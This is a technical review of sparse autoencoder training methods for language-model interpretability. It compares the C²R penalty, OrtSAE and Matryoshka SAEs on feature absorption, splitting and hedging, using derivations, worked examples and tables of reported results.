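1. Shuffle the latents into chunks of 8,192 and find each latent's nearest neighbour in its chunk by decoder cosine.
2. List the latent's activations on every token in the batch as one vector, and take the vector's length. Do the same for the neighbour and add the two lengths.
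3. Multiply the sum by the squared cosine between the two decoder columns, or by zero if the cosine is negative.
4. Average the results over all latents.

If $Z_i$ is the vector of latent $i$'s activations over the batch, $j(i)$ is its nearest neighbour, $\rho_i$ is their cosine with negative values set to zero, and $m$ is the number of latents, the penalty is

$$L_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i^2\left(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\right)$$

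The vector lengths are what make one latent cheaper than two. Suppose a feature occurs at strength 1 on 100 tokens. If one latent fires on all of them, its vector has length $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If two latents with the same decoder direction take 50 tokens each, the lengths add up to $2\sqrt{50}$, or 14.1. L1 and L0 are the same in both cases, so an ordinary sparsity term has no preference, while C²R favours the single latent. (This example and the later worked examples are direct calculations, not published results.)

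The penalty also favours the larger of two unequal latents. If one fires on 90 tokens and the other on 10, the total length is 12.6. A small reduction in one activation of the smaller latent lowers this total three times as much as the same reduction in one activation of the larger latent. The smaller latent therefore tends to shrink, and the larger one can take over its tokens.

C²R's formula doesn't measure co-activation, although Jin and colleagues describe it as a penalty on the co-activation of latents with similar directions. If two duplicate latents both fire at half strength on all 100 tokens, each activation vector has length 5 and the total is 10, the same as for one latent firing at full strength. Duplicates that always fire together therefore don't increase the penalty, and only the ordinary limit on L0 discourages them.

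C²R also can't directly reactivate a silent latent, because it only pushes activations towards zero. When a child latent has absorbed its parent, C²R shrinks the child's activation and turns the child's decoder column away from the parent's, but reactivating the parent still depends on the reconstruction error, as in OrtSAE.

### Testing the guarantee

Jin and colleagues claim a theoretical guarantee against splitting and absorption, which holds under a condition. Their proof concerns a parent latent and a child latent. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the parent feature that the child latent carries when both features are present, so that 0 means no absorption and 1 means full absorption. (The published formula for the child's decoder direction reverses this and makes the two directions identical at $\alpha = 0$, but the activations in the proof follow the stated meaning.) Three sums over the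 batch describe the data:

- $A$ is the sum of the parent feature's squared strengths on tokens where it occurs alone.
- $B$ is the sum of the child feature's squared strengths on tokens with both features.
- $C$ is the sum of the parent feature's squared strengths on tokens with both features.

The two vector lengths then add up to

$$L_{pair}(\alpha) = \sqrt{A + (1-\alpha)^2C} + \sqrt{\alpha^2C + B}$$

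Setting the derivative to zero and squaring both sides gives $\alpha^2A = (1-\alpha)^2B$. The terms in $C$ cancel, and the minimum is at

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

This minimum is never at zero if the child feature occurs at all. Reducing absorption lowers the pair loss until absorption reaches the minimum, and then raises it. Jin and colleagues measured a median $A/B$ of 81.56, which puts the minimum at about 0.10. They report that 88.1% of absorbed pairs were above their own minimum. In the other 11.9%, which they describe as marginal cases with little absorption, more absorption would lower the pair loss.

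The minimum can be much further from zero. Jin and colleagues cite the synthetic data from *A is for Absorption* to support the assumption that $A$ is far larger than $B$. But in that data the parent occurs alone in 20% of samples and with the child in 5%, so $A/B$ is only 4 and the minimum is at one third. The table shows this case for a batch of 1,000 tokens, with both features at strength 1.

| Absorption $\alpha$ | Pair loss | Squared decoder cosine | Pair loss × squared cosine |
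|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 22.36 | 0.10 | 2.24 |
| 0.67 | 22.84 | 0.31 | 7.03 |
| 1 | 24.14 | 0.50 | 12.07 |

The last column, which is closer to what C²R minimises, is lowest at zero absorption. The squared cosine removes the problem with the pair loss because it falls to zero when the decoder columns are at right angles. The preference for zero absorption therefore comes from the decoder's geometry, which the proof leaves out.

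Even at full absorption, most of the pressure comes from the cosine. In this example, the cosine accounts for 83% of the fall in the product as $\alpha$ starts to drop, and the activations account for the rest. With the median $A/B$ of 81.56 and equal strengths on the shared tokens, the cosine's share is 94%. The guarantee also covers only this term of the loss, so the benefit of using fewer active latents may still outweigh it.

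C²R's penalty scales with the activations of both a latent and its nearest neighbour, which also undermines the claim that this scaling protects rare latents. If a rare child latent is inactive throughout a batch while its parent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens, the sum in the formula is still 10, and the penalty still turns the child's column. The scaling protects a rare latent only if its nearest neighbour is also rare or weak.

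### C²R against OrtSAE

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, C²R had a mean absorption rate of 0.066 ± 0.019, and OrtSAE had 0.082 ± 0.020. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the difference is less than twice its standard error. The table also shows the other settings that Jin and colleagues tested, all at an L0 of 100. Each row after the first compares single runs.

| SAEs trained on | Absorption, OrtSAE | Absorption, C²R | Nearest-neighbour cosine, OrtSAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine, C²R |
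|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, mean over seeds | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
| The same layer, 1 billion tokens | 0.106 | 0.065 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| The same layer, The Pile | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.105 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.120 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.0034 | 0.0018 | 0.095 | 0.068 |

C²R had less absorption in every row, so its advantage is probably real, though modest in most settings. It also had lower decoder cosines in every row. The relative gaps in absorption and cosines are both largest on Llama-3-8B, and the smallest gaps also occur together. One would expect this if C²R worked largely as a stronger orthogonality penalty.

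Jin and colleagues' tests of different penalty weights support the same conclusion. As they raised C²R's weight from 0.1 to 10, the mean cosine fell from 0.294 to 0.078 and the absorption rate from 0.193 to 0.043. OrtSAE, in the same comparison, had a mean cosine of 0.105 and an absorption rate of 0.061. Interpolating between the C²R runs gives an absorption rate of about 0.065 at that cosine, so C²R has no visible advantage over OrtSAE when their decoder columns are equally far apart. However, these are single runs, and the noise is large enough to hide a small difference.

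Adding C²R to an OrtSAE doesn't isolate the effect of the activations either. It slightly reduced absorption, as described earlier, but it also lowered the mean cosine from 0.105 to 0.066, below the level for random directions.

The two penalties also weren't tuned equally. Jin and colleagues tried five weights for C²R and chose 5, the strongest that didn't harm reconstruction. They don't report OrtSAE's weight or any search for one. A larger weight might have lowered OrtSAE's decoder cosines and absorption too. A fairer test would vary both weights and compare absorption at equal reconstruction quality, then at equal decoder cosines.

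The best evidence that a penalty on activations can work without separating the columns comes from an ablation by Jin and colleagues. They applied the penalty to every pair of latents with a positive cosine, instead of only to nearest neighbours.

| Version, single runs | Absorption | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Preservation of the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.960 |
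| C²R | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.963 |
| C²R on all pairs | 0.026 | 0.566 | 0.944 |
| C²R without the cosine weighting | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.844 |

With all pairs included, absorption fell to less than half of C²R's usual rate, while the decoder columns overlapped far more than BatchTopK's. As with Matryoshka SAEs, low absorption did not require the lowest cosines. But this version's score for preserving predictions was about 50% further from a perfect 1 than C²R's usual score. Absorption may also have fallen because penalizing so many pairs silenced many specific latents, leaving fewer to absorb anything. Jin and colleagues report no dead-latent rate for this version, so it's hard to tell whether the general latents improved or the specific ones went dead.

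Without the cosine weighting, C²R penalizes all activity, whether or not the latents are similar. Absorption again fell while the cosines rose. The SAE trained this way had the highest AutoInterp score, even though it damaged the model's predictions.

C²R also reduced detected splitting when Jin and colleagues added it to a TopK SAE, from nine extra latents across the 26 letters to two. The same happened with AbsTopK, a version that allows negative activations. This drop is larger than in any published comparison of OrtSAE with BatchTopK. But C²R and OrtSAE had the same split count in four of the five single-run comparisons above, so the result doesn't show that C²R handles splitting better than OrtSAE.

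On the bias-removal test, SCR, C²R scored 0.105 and OrtSAE 0.086, a gap too small to be reliable by the standard of Chanin's audit.

### How Matryoshka training protects general latents

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the reconstruction task instead of adding a penalty on similarity. They put the latents in a fixed order and required several groups, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation by themselves. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents, the loss is

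$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

Here, $\alpha$ is the weight of the term that revives dead latents. In the main experiment, the dictionary sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The encoder runs once, and BatchTopK selects the active latents from the whole dictionary. The loss sums five reconstruction errors, one for each size. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 contribute only to the full one. Common, broadly useful features therefore tend to occupy the early positions.

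The parent-and-child example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the parent latent is in the smallest dictionary and the child latent is only in the largest. On an input $p + c$, a dictionary with only the parent latent has a squared error of 1 if that latent fires correctly, since only $c$ is missing. If the parent latent stays off, the error is 2, because the dictionary has no child latent to make up for it. In the main experiment, four of the five dictionaries would have the parent latent but not the child, so full absorption would add 4 to the total error.

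This pressure acts directly on whether the parent latent fires, which a penalty on decoder columns affects only indirectly. Once the parent fires at the right strength, only $c$ remains for the child latent to reconstruct, so the child's best decoder column is orthogonal to the parent's. The direct effect on firing may explain why Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption than OrtSAE despite higher average cosines.

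The protection depends on the order in which latents enter, so it doesn't apply when a parent and child enter at the same dictionary size, and 53% of the latents enter only at the last size. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random during training, so that a boundary could fall between any two latents, but fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma. An orthogonality penalty might help with pairs that enter together. Jin and colleagues tested C²R on TopK, BatchTopK, AbsTopK and OrtSAE, but not on a Matryoshka SAE.

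Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree. An ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when their children were present, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost exactly. However, the Matryoshka SAE also had a control that kept its L0 near the true value, and researchers don't know that value for a real model.

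A small language model trained on children's stories provides a more realistic example. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names but also kept a general female-word latent with no such exceptions.

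On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. BatchTopK needed about three latents per letter on average, compared with one for Matryoshka. These results are much stronger evidence on splitting than any for OrtSAE, partly because the low L0 left more splitting to remove.

The extra reconstructions increased training time by about 50%, compared with 4–11% for OrtSAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in activations, and BatchTopK explained 72%. Bussmann and colleagues expected somewhat worse reconstruction, since absorption and splitting help BatchTopK reconstruct activations. At higher L0, both SAEs affected the language model's loss about equally.

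### Feature hedging

Matryoshka training has another drawback that absorption scores don't measure. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, much as one with too low an L0 does. If the SAE has a latent for one feature but no room for a correlated one, that latent also represents part of the missing feature. They call this hedging because the latent reconstructs two features imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

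Their simplest example has one latent and two orthogonal features. The parent $p$ occurs in 25% of samples, and the child $c$ occurs in 5%, always with the parent. The trained latent's cosine with $c$ was about a quarter of its cosine with $p$. A short calculation gives the same result. Let the latent's encoder and decoder both point along $\cos\theta\,p + \sin\theta\,c$, and ignore the biases. The expected squared length that the latent reconstructs is

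$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

which is largest when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, so $\tan\theta$ is 0.24. The expected error falls from 0.050 for a latent along $p$ alone to 0.038, a reduction of 24%.

Reconstruction error causes this mixing, whereas the sparsity term causes absorption. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help when the child feature never occurs without the parent, because adding the child to the parent's latent doesn't make that latent fire more often. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one included a negative component of the other. In the tests where the features were correlated but not strictly hierarchical, an SAE with two latents instead of one learned both features correctly.

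To measure hedging in language-model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder column should move along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Hedging was far more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, which learned to fire on links to CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute common in such links.

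The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are effectively narrow SAEs, so training pushes them to hedge too. The smallest dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues used on Gemma had 2,048 latents, and separate SAEs of that width hedged severely. A hedged parent latent also passes the absorption test easily. In the example above, it fires 24% more strongly when the child is present than when the parent is alone. An SAE can therefore have a very low absorption rate even if its latents blend several features.

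Hedging could also explain the negative cosines between sibling concepts that Costa and colleagues found in Matryoshka SAEs. Suppose a parent's decoder column is $p + 0.1(c_1 + c_2 + c_3)$, where the child features $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are orthogonal. When the parent latent fires at 1 on $p + c_1$, the first child latent has to supply $0.9c_1 - 0.1c_2 - 0.1c_3$. The other child latents make similar corrections, so any two of them have a cosine of −0.20 even though the true features are orthogonal.

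Absorption subtracts part of the child from the parent's encoder row, while hedging adds part of it. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each nested dictionary's loss its own weight, so that the two effects could cancel. With a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary, an SAE recovered four synthetic features almost perfectly. When the three children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest.

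One experiment on Gemma-2-2B used five nested dictionaries, each with 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. Over ten seeds, this weighting improved sparse probing and the split count compared with both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE, and absorption stayed low. SCR scores were higher with larger weights on the inner dictionaries, which the researchers couldn't explain.

### Partial absorption and stability

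Matryoshka SAEs can also leave parent latents active but too weak. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on activations from three image encoders. They linked latents into hierarchies by how often a parent fires when its child does, then compared how strongly the linked latents fired. They found that Matryoshka SAEs reduced full absorption, but stronger child activations still tended to come with weaker parent activations, which they call soft absorption.

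The nested-dictionary design also produced mostly abstract latents, with little difference in specificity between parents and children. Another Matryoshka design, which nests different levels of sparsity, gave deeper hierarchies and more consistent firing. These results come from images, so they may not carry over to text. The method also links only latents that often fire together, so a fully absorbed pair would not appear in the hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents and children could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

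*SAEBench* includes a separate score for partial absorption, which could show whether the same thing happens in language models. But Jin and colleagues reported only the standard absorption rate for C²R, OrtSAE and Matryoshka SAEs.

Nested dictionaries don't guarantee a stable set of latents either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the early latents may differ between training runs, even if they are general and useful in every run. Someone who finds a good "starts with S" latent in one Matryoshka SAE may therefore not find its counterpart after retraining with another seed or a different L0.
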